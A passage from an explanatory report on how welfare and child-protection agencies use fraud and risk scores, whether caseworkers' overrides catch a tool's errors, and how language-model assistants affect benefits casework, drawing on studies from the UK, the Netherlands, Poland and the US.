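About 906,000 of those reviews found nothing wrong. Each began with a message in the claimant's online account asking for evidence, usually within two weeks, and an agent then normally interviewed the claimant by phone. Agents can send reminders, pause the review for someone in hospital, or call first if they are worried about a claimant's welfare. But the DWP can suspend the benefit of anyone who misses the deadline, so a person can lose money without any officer having found a mistake in the claim.

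The same unusual circumstances that might get a claimant falsely flagged can also make it much harder for them to prove that they are honest. Suppose the hotel cleaner had been claiming Universal Credit while she lived in staff housing. A reviewer asks for her tenancy agreement, which someone with an ordinary lease could upload in five minutes. She never had one, and the hotel has closed and doesn't answer her letters.

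The DWP found that flagged requests for advances that caseworkers later approved took a median of one day longer than requests that raised no concern. A day matters to someone who needs an advance to buy food, but this delay is far milder than the months that some families spent without Child Benefit after HMRC's travel-data exercise. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and it excludes honest people whom caseworkers refused, although they can apply again.

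There is less evidence about delay in Targeted Case Reviews. CPAG's *DWP's Targeted Case Review* reports, from a 2023 freedom of information reply, that the DWP did not record how long it took to contact claimants under review. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of the scheme, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through a review. They conclude that the scheme raises significant questions about how to keep the process fair. A sample this small can reveal kinds of harm but not how common they are. An earlier article by Tomlinson and other legal scholars, *Targeted Case Reviews* (2023), warned that a review was likely to cause distress, and recalled the scandal over Concentrix, a company that had checked tax credit claims for the government.

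A flag can also change how an officer interprets ambiguous evidence. If a cleaner living in staff housing has no tenancy agreement, an officer doing a routine check may assume that such housing doesn't come with one, while an officer looking for fraud may suspect that the cleaner is hiding something. The DWP tries to prevent this by not telling officers which requests for advances its model flagged, but the setting can still lead them to expect fraud. In October 2026, the DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* announced that banks would start flagging the accounts of claimants who might have too much in savings or have spent too long abroad. It says that a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing" but opens by putting "benefits cheats" on notice, so an officer who reads it has to disregard the headline to treat flagged claimants fairly.

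### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The actions that follow a fraud flag can do far more damage than the flag itself. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications officers should check by hand. Over the following years, the authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for fraud or repayment, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The risk score was only one of several causes, although people often describe the affair as an algorithm scandal.

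Risk scores for Dutch childcare benefit applications influenced whom officers investigated. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the scoring model flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch nationals. The model also adjusted itself from experience without meaningful human oversight, so an early bias could strengthen over time. The officers who checked flagged applications didn't know why the score was high, so they could ask for more documents but couldn't judge whether the suspicion made sense.

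The size of the debts came from a different source. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and until 2019 the authority reclaimed a whole year's benefit from parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share. Suppose childcare costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000, and a mother can prove only €1,700 of her €2,000 contribution. A proportionate rule would treat her costs as €11,700 and let her keep five-sixths of that:

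$$10{,}000 - \tfrac{5}{6} \times 11{,}700 = 250$$

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a claimant who would otherwise have owed €250 owed €10,000. The risk score didn't set that amount, and even a perfectly unbiased model would have left the rule in place. The country's highest administrative court upheld this strict reading of the law for years before reversing its position in October 2019.

Policy made matters worse, because politicians had demanded a tougher approach to benefit fraud and the authority often refused a normal repayment plan to parents whom it accused of intent or gross negligence. Some victims came under suspicion without a risk score. In 2014, investigators who distrusted one childminding agency collectively punished more than 200 families who used it, stopping their benefits without first establishing that each family had done something wrong.

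Amnesty International describes evictions, debt and broken families among the consequences. This harm can't be divided neatly between the score and the other causes. Without the repayment rule, a false flag would usually have meant some paperwork and a delay for a family. Strict officers applying that rule would still have ruined families without the score, though perhaps not so disproportionately families with foreign nationality.

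### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Other European authorities had done little to check whether their scores were biased. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* states that Rotterdam had never tested whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The French family benefits agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

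Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, scored applications for social assistance before the city awarded any money. Catching a mistake at that stage can spare the applicant a debt later. According to a newspaper article republished by the Pulitzer Center, the city cared more about protecting vulnerable citizens than about catching as many fraudsters as possible. The Dutch government's algorithm register states that Smart Check used 15 pieces of information and learned from past cases, and that an employee in the city's enforcement department checked the applications it selected.

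Mark, a technology speaker, says in the blog post *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* that the developers left sensitive characteristics out of the inputs and used an "explainable boosting machine". This kind of model adds up a separate contribution from each input, and sometimes from pairs of inputs, so developers can see what raised a score. The early version was still biased against migrants and men.

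The developers responded by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. In one standard method, each case from group $g$ with outcome $y$ gets the weight

$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

where $P$ is the share of past cases. Take an invented set of 1,000 investigations, in which 200 of 400 migrants and 180 of 600 other people had a problem with their application. A migrant with a problem gets a weight of $0.4 \times 0.38 / 0.2 = 0.76$, and a migrant without one gets 1.24. After similar changes for everyone else, 38% of each group has a problem in the weighted data, so the model has less reason to treat facts associated with migrants as warning signs.

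But this balances only the past cases. If new applicants differ from them, the flags may become unbalanced again, possibly in the other direction. Something like this happened in Amsterdam, where the corrected model was biased against Dutch nationals and women. Mark's account supports the direction of the change, but he gives no figures for its size.

The decision to stop was political as well as technical. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the 2023 pilot produced positive results on the measures the city had chosen. These results are compatible with the new bias, because a model can do well on some measures and badly on others. A council representing people affected by the policy had objected to the use of personal data and to possible discrimination, and had identified inputs that might cause it. The developers made changes before the pilot, but the elected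 city council shared these concerns and the city abandoned the project.

Some critics, including Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who had been advising the city informally, would have objected even to an unbiased model. Braun, Geiger and Guo report in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* that he was astonished to hear that the city planned to put every application through an algorithm.

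### How else could an agency choose?

Agencies have a good answer to the general complaint that scores subject innocent people to checks: every other method does too. The DWP points out that it can't ignore fraud, and that asking everyone for full evidence would burden all legitimate claimants. It previously required face-to-face appointments before paying advances.

Suppose an agency has 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 contain errors, and its score is three times as good as random selection:

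| Method | Reviews | Errors found | Correct claims reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Risk score | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Random selection, same errors found | 3,000 | 300 | 2,700 |

Finding 300 errors by random selection would put almost four times as many correct claims through a review as targeting by score would. This is a strong argument for targeting if the score really is that good. The DWP's figure of 2.9 for advances is close to that performance, but it is based on caseworkers' refusals rather than proven fraud.

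Random selection, however, spreads the burden evenly. Suppose 500 of the 700 correct claims that the score selects come from a group with only 900 correct claims. Someone in that group with a correct claim has a 56% chance of being reviewed, against about 2.5% for everyone else with a correct claim. Random selection would give everyone a 10% chance for the same number of reviews, or 30% if the agency wanted to find as many errors as it does with the score. Some people might reasonably prefer more reviews to such unequal ones, particularly if the same people were reviewed year after year.

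A random sample also shows how common errors are among people nobody suspects, which a score can't do, and so helps with the problem of selective labels. According to DutchNews.nl (2018), half of 100 people flagged by a fraud tool that several Dutch councils used turned out to be cheating. But without a random sample of claimants checked to the same standard, nobody can say how much the tool contributed to that result.

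Officers could instead choose cases themselves. They can act on a detail that the database lacks, such as a strange answer in an interview, but they can also act on a surname or an accent, and they seldom leave a record that would let anyone measure how often this happens. The childminding case in the Netherlands is a reason not to assume that their suspicions do less harm than a model's. Another article from the Pulitzer Center reports that Paul de Koning, who managed Amsterdam's pilot, hoped Smart Check would remove bias from the city's benefits system. To find out whether it did, the city had to compare the people the model flagged with those its officers would have picked, and then check enough applicants whom neither had chosen to see what both had missed.

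## Do officers notice when a score is wrong, and do their overrides help?

Amsterdam intended an employee to examine each application that Smart Check flagged, so the tool would not refuse anyone by itself. Many agencies describe this kind of review as the safeguard against a wrong score. It reduces mistakes only if officers correct more of the tool's errors than they introduce, which is hard when the tool is usually right.

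### When an override helps

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to investigate a claim. Let $e$ be the tool's error rate, $c$ the share of its errors that the officer corrects, and $a$ the share of its correct results that she wrongly changes. Her review removes $ec$ errors per case and adds $(1-e)a$, so it helps only if

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,a$$

When 2% of scores are wrong, an officer's overrides reduce errors only if $c$, the share of wrong scores she corrects, is more than 49 times $a$, the share of correct scores she wrongly changes. An officer who corrected every wrong score would still add more errors than she removed if she changed more than one in 49 correct scores. When 40% of scores are wrong, $c$ need only be more than 1.5 times $a$.

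In the earlier two-group example, the tool was wrong on 2% of routine claims and 40% of unusual ones. Suppose an officer corrects half of the tool's errors and wrongly changes 5% of its correct results. With the same skill on both groups, she raises the error rate on routine claims to 5.9% but cuts it on unusual claims to 23%.

The condition assumes that both kinds of error are equally harmful. If each error she corrects would have done $k$ times as much harm as each one she adds, the left-hand side becomes $k\,e\,c$. With $k = 10$ and a 2% error rate, $c$ has to be only 4.9 times $a$. The condition also assumes that there are only two possible answers, so that reversing a wrong one always gives the right one. An officer who rejects a wrong home-care funding level may choose another wrong level.

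An officer's overrides help overall only if more than half of them change wrong results. An agency could estimate that share by re-examining a sample of the cases its officers changed, if it can find out what the right answers were.

### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

Researchers seldom know which of a tool's results were wrong, so they can rarely measure $c$. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave them a chance to do so. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to the county's child welfare hotline, a worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending someone to investigate the family. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given workers a score from 1 to 20. It uses county records to estimate how likely the agency is to remove the child from home later or to receive another report about the child.

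For more than a year, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool miscalculated parts of some families' histories. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have displayed, using data on 11,802 reports. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

Workers often compensated for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. Of the families screened in, investigators opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15% of the rest. This suggests that the workers had noticed signs of real danger, although nobody knows what investigators would have found in the families who were screened out.

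They were worse at spotting inflated scores. They screened in reports with inflated scores about as often as reports with correct ones, except at the top of the scale. This matters for benefits because an inflated fraud score can put an honest claimant under suspicion.

The county labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if a child's removal score was 18 or more, at the top of the scale, but a worker could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval. Workers screened in 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those labelled by mistake. This means they rejected 43% of the mistaken labels. Unless mistakes were very common, they also rejected about a third of the correct ones.

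If the corrected score is the standard, these figures are discouraging. Workers rejected 34% of the labels overall, so more than 17% of all labels would have to be mistaken ones that they rejected for the overrides to help. As they rejected 43% of mistaken labels, that requires an error rate $e$ with

$$0.43\,e > 0.17, \quad \text{or} \quad e > 0.40$$

The fault was usually mild, so the real error rate was probably much lower. But the corrected score is a poor standard for judging the workers, because screening out a report can be right even when the score is accurate. For example, a call about a family with a long history may describe nothing the law treats as maltreatment, or an investigator may have visited the family the month before.

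De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers heard the caller's account and could open the underlying records, which still showed the correct history. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, and recruits who had always had a score might have done worse. The tool showed no reasons for its scores. With reasons, workers might have spotted the false zeros, but they might also have felt less need to open the records.

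### The racial gap in Allegheny County

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the county had let the same tool decide alone. They assumed it would screen in every child with a score of 15 or more, and compared the result with workers' actual decisions between August 2016 and May 2018. They estimated that the gap between the screen-in rates for Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points with the tool alone, compared with 9 points with the workers.

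The county then told them that some of the data they had used contained errors, and supplied a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations:

| Who decided | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
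| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The main finding held in the corrected data. The tool alone would have screened in about 59% of these children, compared with 47% for the workers, and a lower overall rate can shrink the percentage-point gap between the two groups. But the ratio of the groups' rates also fell, from 1.36 with the tool alone to 1.16 with the workers, so the lower overall rate doesn't by itself explain the result.

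The last row of the table shows that the workers' gap was about the same before the tool arrived, so having the score did little to make their decisions more equal. The workers mainly stopped the tool from making those decisions less equal. A post of the same name by GroupLens (2022), a research group that included some of the paper's authors, gives an example of how workers could do this. One worker looked through parents' criminal and medical records only for evidence of drug abuse, and regarded a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the present report.

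A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, because the two groups may have had different needs. So Cheng and colleagues also tried to measure accuracy. They counted a decision to screen in as accurate if the agency removed the child within two years or received another report within two months, and a decision to screen out as accurate if neither happened. In the original data, the tool was accurate for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers.

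Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was more accurate. More fundamentally, an investigation can itself lead to a removal, so the decision to investigate can change the outcome used to test it.

### Better results without following the score

A randomised trial in another American county avoids some of these problems by measuring harm with hospital records. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) studied child protection teams in Colorado between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five people discussed new reports and decided which families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would remove the child within two years. For the other families, the screen showed no score. The trial covered 4,681 children.

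Children whose teams could see a score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.03 fewer per child from a base of 0.17. This result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). The first version of *Better Together?* reported a 29% reduction. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), and all six kinds of visit fell. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds in advance but not the method of combining them. Other methods gave similar results.

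The teams achieved this without investigating more families or looking into high-scoring children more often, even though the score did predict harm. This may be partly because the agency already knew many of the high-scoring children. About 30% of those with the highest score had been through an investigation in the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

An officer can be right to depart from an accurate score, because the score measures risk and she has to decide whether acting would help. Suppose one child has a score of 20, which in this county meant a 48% chance of removal, and another has a score of 15, which meant 14%. A social worker already sees the first child every week, so a new investigation would reduce the risk of harm by only one percentage point. Nobody is visiting the second child, and an investigation would reduce the risk by six points. (Both reductions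 are invented.) A team with time for one investigation should choose the second child, despite the lower score.

The teams' notes suggest that the score also changed what they discussed. The score summarised the family's history but contained nothing about the new allegation, and teams that could see it paid more attention to what had changed in the family. The gains came mostly in complicated reports, including those that workers said they were unsure about.

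The trial compared officers who had a score with officers who didn't. Legal and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the score alone decided, so the trial doesn't directly measure the value of being able to override it. Grimon and Mills estimated by simulation that the teams with the tool would have done better than the tool alone on both child safety and equal treatment, but this depends on assumptions that the trial could not test. Among children with below-median scores, access to the tool removed a large gap in investigation rates between Black children and others, but this evidence is also thin because only 170 children in the whole sample were Black.

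Officers in Northampton County responded to scores more directly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals there. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the evaluation found no evidence that racial disparities grew. So a score can improve decisions when officers act on its highest values, and perhaps also when it only redirects their attention, as in Colorado.

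### What caseworkers say when they see a score

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of what officers said while making decisions. The transcripts came from 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams discussed 207 reports. A randomly chosen subset of the reports went to teams with access to a score much like the one in the trial.

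Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant. The screen also showed the probability of removal for each score, which could have helped, but the caseworkers discussed only the score from 1 to 20. Middle scores were therefore least useful in doubtful cases, where caseworkers most wanted help.

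When an extreme score matched the team's view, they welcomed it and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning a score that agreed with the team. Any review of this kind has this weakness, because an officer and a tool can make the same mistake. An adjudicator who thought that the hotel cleaner had simply resigned would not suspect an error if a rule engine reached the same conclusion.

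When the score differed from their own judgement, caseworkers usually found reasons to discount it. They said that the tool gave too much weight to old records, or had no data on a recent divorce, a parent who had stopped taking medication, or a counsellor who was already helping. Many of these objections were reasonable, since the tool did not use the new report. Others were guesses. Several caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, although the tool did not use parents' criminal records. Some admitted that they hadn't read the training materials.

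The score changed the team's decision only twice. Both times the team had decided against a new investigation, then reconsidered after seeing a high score (16 and 20). Across all the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the score and the decision.

These caseworkers clearly did not defer to the tool, but the transcripts can't show whether they were right to resist it, because the study did not follow the children afterwards. The recordings also date from soon after the tool was introduced, and the caseworkers knew researchers would watch them.

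The score may have had so little effect partly because of when teams saw it. The Douglas County teams looked at it after they had discussed the case and reached a view. In Grimon and Mills' trial, the team looked up the score after hearing the allegation and before deliberating. Showing the score late protects an officer's independent judgement, but by then she may only look for reasons to keep her answer. Neither study varied the order, so this explanation is a guess.

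### Automation bias and welcome advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish two forms. An officer may overlook a dangerous case because the tool did not flag it, or take action against someone because the tool flagged them. They contrast this bias with algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a tool make mistakes ignore it even when it is right. The hotline workers they studied showed neither tendency strongly.

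Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants made a hypothetical decision after receiving advice and other information that contradicted it. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the three experiments, which involved 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants respectively.

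This is good evidence that people don't defer to a computer merely because it is a computer. But it doesn't show that they resist bad advice, because they may follow a mistaken human expert just as readily. An honest claimant with an inflated fraud score is no better off if the officer would have trusted a colleague's hunch just as much.

Participants in the second experiment also followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. Officers who did the same would accept a false flag against a member of a distrusted group and override the same flag against somebody else. Their overrides could then reduce the total number of errors but leave that group with a larger share of those that remain.

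The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, the improvement may fade over time, or may not appear in countries that haven't had a similar scandal.

From 2014, Polish employment offices used a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles, based on their details and their answers in an interview. The profile determined what help they could get. The clerk who conducted the interview could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks did so in fewer than one case in 100. Critics of the system blamed clerks' lack of time, their fear of what supervisors would say, and their belief that the computer was objective.

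A low override rate doesn't by itself prove that review is failing. If only one profile in 200 was wrong, clerks who changed one in 200 could have corrected every error. But if one in ten was wrong, clerks who changed fewer than one in 100 left at least nine-tenths of the errors in place. Nobody measured the error rate, but the second case is much more plausible because job prospects are hard to predict. Clerks may also have changed an interview answer to get the profile they wanted, which would not be recorded as an override.

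### Does a human reviewer make a bad tool respectable?

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks agencies and legislators have placed far too much faith in human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys policies that require a person to supervise a government algorithm. He argues that most of the research shows people cannot protect the public from a tool's errors, biases and inflexibility, as these policies require.

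He also concludes that requiring human oversight creates a false sense of security, so a government may adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected as too unreliable. This would matter even if some officers reviewed cases well. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the officials who chose the tool can blame the officer who approved the result. HMRC's travel-data exercise gives this worry some support, since HMRC cited its staff's role in decisions they had made without the most useful check.

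The child welfare studies are the strongest evidence against Green's argument. In Allegheny County, officers corrected for many scores that were too low, though no one had told them the tool was faulty, and they kept much of its racial disparity out of their decisions. In Colorado, teams that were free to ignore the score seem to have protected children better than teams without one. People can evidently work well with an imperfect tool, and a government that abandoned human review because it often fails would lose these benefits.

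But this reply answers only part of his argument. Of these studies, only De-Arteaga and colleagues' directly tests whether officers detect wrong scores, and its officers were poor at detecting most of the inflated ones. All the child welfare evidence comes from agencies that opened their tools to outside researchers. These agencies are probably better run than average, and their officers had information and time that many benefits offices don't provide.

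Green's argument is therefore too pessimistic about what people can do, but right about what a rule can guarantee. We can't infer $c$ or $a$ from a requirement that an officer approve each result. A government that relies on her to catch errors needs evidence that she does so in her own office and on the kind of case she handles.

### Why some reviews work better than others

The officers who did well had information that the tool lacked. The Allegheny workers could listen to the caller and open the original records. The experienced officers in HMRC's pilot could check tax records as well as the travel data. An officer who sees only the data that produced the score can't find facts missing from it, such as a family's return by ferry, although she can check the arithmetic.

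Access to information is not enough, though. Polish clerks could have asked the unemployed person in front of them anything. Michigan's staff could have contacted the people they accused of fraud, yet many of the findings they helped make were wrong.

Time probably explains some of the difference. The Douglas County teams spent about 12 minutes on an average report and up to 40 on a difficult one. An officer with 80 flagged claims to clear in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each, which may be too short to reach the claimant by phone. De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research, much of it on pilots and medical staff, which found that people rely too much on a tool when tasks are complex and time is short.

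Targets may also encourage officers to accept a flag without questioning it, although none of these studies varied them. If an agency judges officers by the number of files they close, time spent on a phone call that would reveal an unusual fact counts against them. If it judges them by the amount of fraud they find, agreeing with the flag is the safer choice. The child protection agencies, by contrast, could investigate only a limited number of families. Visiting one meant leaving out another, so workers had a reason to ask which family needed the visit more. Benefits officers don't have to compare claims in this way, because refusing one doesn't require them to approve another.

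Officers who disagree with a tool may also need a supervisor's approval, or may worry about being overruled. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to screen out a report with the mandatory label. They screened in 58% of such high-risk reports before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards, though the score itself must have caused some of this rise. After deciding to screen out a report, one team in Douglas County worried that a supervisor might overturn the decision "because of the score".

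Officers usually risk more by doing less than a score suggests than by doing more. If a child comes to harm after an officer dismissed a score of 20, people will ask why she ignored the warning, but few will hear about a needless investigation. Both of the changed decisions in Douglas County were towards doing more. Similarly, if an officer clears a flagged claim that turns out to be fraudulent, the file will show that she had reason to be suspicious. But if she refuses an honest claimant, an agency that treats every refusal as a correct referral, as the DWP does with Universal Credit advances, will record her mistake as a success for the model.

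## What do language-model assistants change in benefits casework?

A language-model assistant writes some of the text an officer uses to form her view of a case, such as an explanation of the rules or a summary of the file, whereas a risk score gives her a number to compare with her own view. If the text leaves out the fact that decides the case, she may never learn of it.

### How an assistant can miss the decisive fact

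Suppose an adviser asks a chatbot how much housing support a client can get, describing him as a single 28-year-old private renter. The chatbot gives the shared-room rate, but the client is exempt because he spent four months in supported homeless accommodation. The adviser didn't mention this because she didn't know it mattered, and the chatbot's reply included neither a question about it nor a list of exemptions.

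A summary can be accurate and still omit a fact that matters to the decision. Suppose the hotel cleaner's file is 30 pages long and mentions only once that the hotel closed her staff housing. "The claimant resigned" and "the claimant resigned after losing her housing" are both accurate, but only the second would prompt an adjudicator to consider whether she had good cause.

An assistant that drafts questions may include the ones adjudicators usually ask about a resignation, such as whether the worker gave notice or complained to a manager, but omit the question of where she lived. An assistant that drafts letters may give the usual reason for a refusal instead of the real one, so the claimant appeals on the wrong point.

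An officer can spot an irrelevant question by reading the assistant's draft. Finding an omission uses up some of the time the assistant saved, because she has to go back to the file or the claimant.

### Right and wrong advice about food assistance

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, measured how caseworkers respond to a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. They recruited 125 caseworkers from California non-profits that help people apply for SNAP. Between May and July 2025, each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the state's SNAP rules. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that agencies often make, and SNAP quality-control specialists verified the answers.

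Thirty-one caseworkers worked unaided. The other 94 saw a suggestion beside each question, which appeared gradually on the screen as if a chatbot were typing it. In fact the researchers had prepared right and wrong suggestions in advance, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They could therefore set the chatbot's accuracy for each caseworker, at one of ten levels between 53% and 100%:

| Chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers | Average score |
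|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

The best chatbots raised caseworkers' scores by 27 percentage points, and even the worst raised them by 8. Guessing would have scored 20 to 25%. Caseworkers took about as long per question with a chatbot as without one.

These averages conceal the damage that a wrong suggestion does. For 35 questions, some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, so Gosciak and colleagues could compare how people answered the same questions with right advice, wrong advice and none:

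| Difficulty (number of questions) | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |

On easy questions, wrong advice cut accuracy from 75% to about 30%, so many caseworkers gave up correct answers they would have reached alone. The size of this drop is uncertain because it was measured on only four questions. The researchers also classed questions as easy because the unaided group had done well on them, which probably makes the 75% slightly too high. But wrong advice lowered accuracy at every level of difficulty.

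### How accurate does the chatbot need to be?

As with overrides, whether the advice helps depends on how often it is wrong. Let $u$ be a caseworker's accuracy without advice, $r$ her accuracy with right advice and $w$ her accuracy with wrong advice. If the chatbot is right on a share $p$ of questions, she will on average get $pr + (1-p)w$ of them right. That beats working alone only if

$$p > \frac{u-w}{r-w}$$

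Based on the figures in the table, a chatbot must be right about 81% of the time to help with easy questions, 56% with medium ones and 17% with hard ones. This assumes that caseworkers respond to suggestions the same way however good the chatbot is. The study roughly supports that assumption, since caseworkers agreed with suggestions at rates that did not differ significantly with the chatbot's quality.

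Whether a chatbot helps a caseworker depends on its accuracy on the kind of question being asked. Four of the 45 questions had answers that depended on the client's circumstances. For example, only clients who are over 60 or disabled can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Caseworkers got 33% of these questions right unaided, 68% with right advice and 7% with wrong advice. A chatbot that was 90% accurate overall but only 30% accurate on questions like these would reduce caseworkers' accuracy on them from 33% to about 25%, while improving their overall score.

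These four questions come closest in the study to unusual cases, but they are still much easier than many real ones. A card above the question gave the client's age and disability status, so nobody had to ask to learn the decisive fact.

### Why the gains level off

The caseworkers were poor at judging how often their chatbot was right. After the test, they estimated what share of its suggestions had been correct, and the correlation between their estimates and the true share was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They said they had followed about 70% of the suggestions. Years of experience were only weakly associated with better scores.

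Once the chatbot's accuracy passed about 80%, the caseworkers' scores lagged further and further behind it. Caseworkers with a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate could have matched it by copying its answers, but they averaged 76%. Those whose chatbot gave only right answers still got about a third of the hard questions wrong. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau".

Correcting a chatbot's mistake helps only if the caseworker accepts the correction. On the study's 35 questions, replacing a wrong suggestion with a right one raised accuracy by about 54 percentage points, compared with the 100 expected if caseworkers always followed the chatbot. At that rate, making a chatbot 10 points more accurate would improve caseworkers' scores by about 5 points. The study can't show whether the gains eventually stop altogether, because the difference between the top two groups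 was 3 points, with a margin of error of roughly 7.

Gosciak and colleagues conclude that, as chatbots improve, caseworkers' failure to use correct advice will be a much bigger problem than incorrect advice. Their test supports this well, since a caseworker who copied every answer from an 85% accurate chatbot would have been more accurate than the average caseworker who combined its advice with her own judgement. But encouraging caseworkers to trust a chatbot more will also make them accept more of its mistakes, unless they can tell which answers are wrong.

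Quoting the relevant policy beside each answer might help caseworkers do that. Nava, the company whose chatbot inspired the experiment, already includes such quotations, but the suggestions in the experiment had none. A quotation lets a caseworker check the rule the chatbot applied, though it won't reveal an exception the chatbot missed.

The experiment also gave caseworkers better advice than they would normally get, because the researchers chose the most helpful correct suggestion for each question and caseworkers didn't have to work out what to ask. When the researchers tested Nava's chatbot on 89 questions, it got 85% right as multiple-choice questions and 76% as open questions. About 37% of the caseworkers failed an attention check, although excluding them made little difference to the results.

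These caseworkers help clients with a dozen or more programmes but don't decide claims. Only about half of the questions resembled situations they met day to day. A state eligibility worker who specialises in SNAP would find more of the questions easy, so she would gain less from right advice and could lose more from wrong advice.

### Drafting questions in Colorado

Magesh and colleagues tested their assistant with eight unemployment insurance adjudicators in Colorado, who drafted follow-up questions for 200 past claims in which the worker had quit. Each adjudicator used the assistant one week and worked without it the next. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the assistant and two without, which produced 788 drafts in total. Six reviewers from the agency's quality team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing how either had been produced.

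All eight adjudicators called the assistant useful, and six said they would use it regularly, though only half thought it saved time. It saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance (p = 0.8). The reviewers did not clearly prefer the assisted drafts (p = 0.37). Adjudicators with the assistant asked slightly more questions on average (4.3 versus 3.8). They handled some simple claims faster, but in complex ones editing took up the time they had saved.

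An agency that had compared the new drafts only with its past work might have reached the opposite conclusion. In 90 comparisons, the reviewers preferred the model's unedited draft 54% of the time and the questionnaire the agency had originally sent 31% of the time, though this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.1). But the reviewers also preferred the drafts that adjudicators wrote unaided during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or may have been helped by having no backlog and a clearer screen. They may also have taken more care because researchers were watching.

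Magesh and colleagues argue that the assistant could still help when an agency has a backlog and many new staff. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they might have missed. The reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it, and the gap in quality between them and their colleagues disappeared. The argument is plausible, but it depends on two people whom the researchers grouped by their answers to a survey after the trial.

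Adjudicators showed little sign of over-relying on the model. They used 22% of its drafts unchanged and almost completely rewrote 1%, and reviewers preferred the edited drafts to the originals. But the researchers did not plant mistakes in the drafts, so the trial couldn't measure how often adjudicators miss them. An adjudicator can improve the wording of four questions without noticing that a fifth is missing. The trial also couldn't measure whether the assistant would have led to more correct decisions, because no claimant answered the questions.

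### Why did only one group improve?

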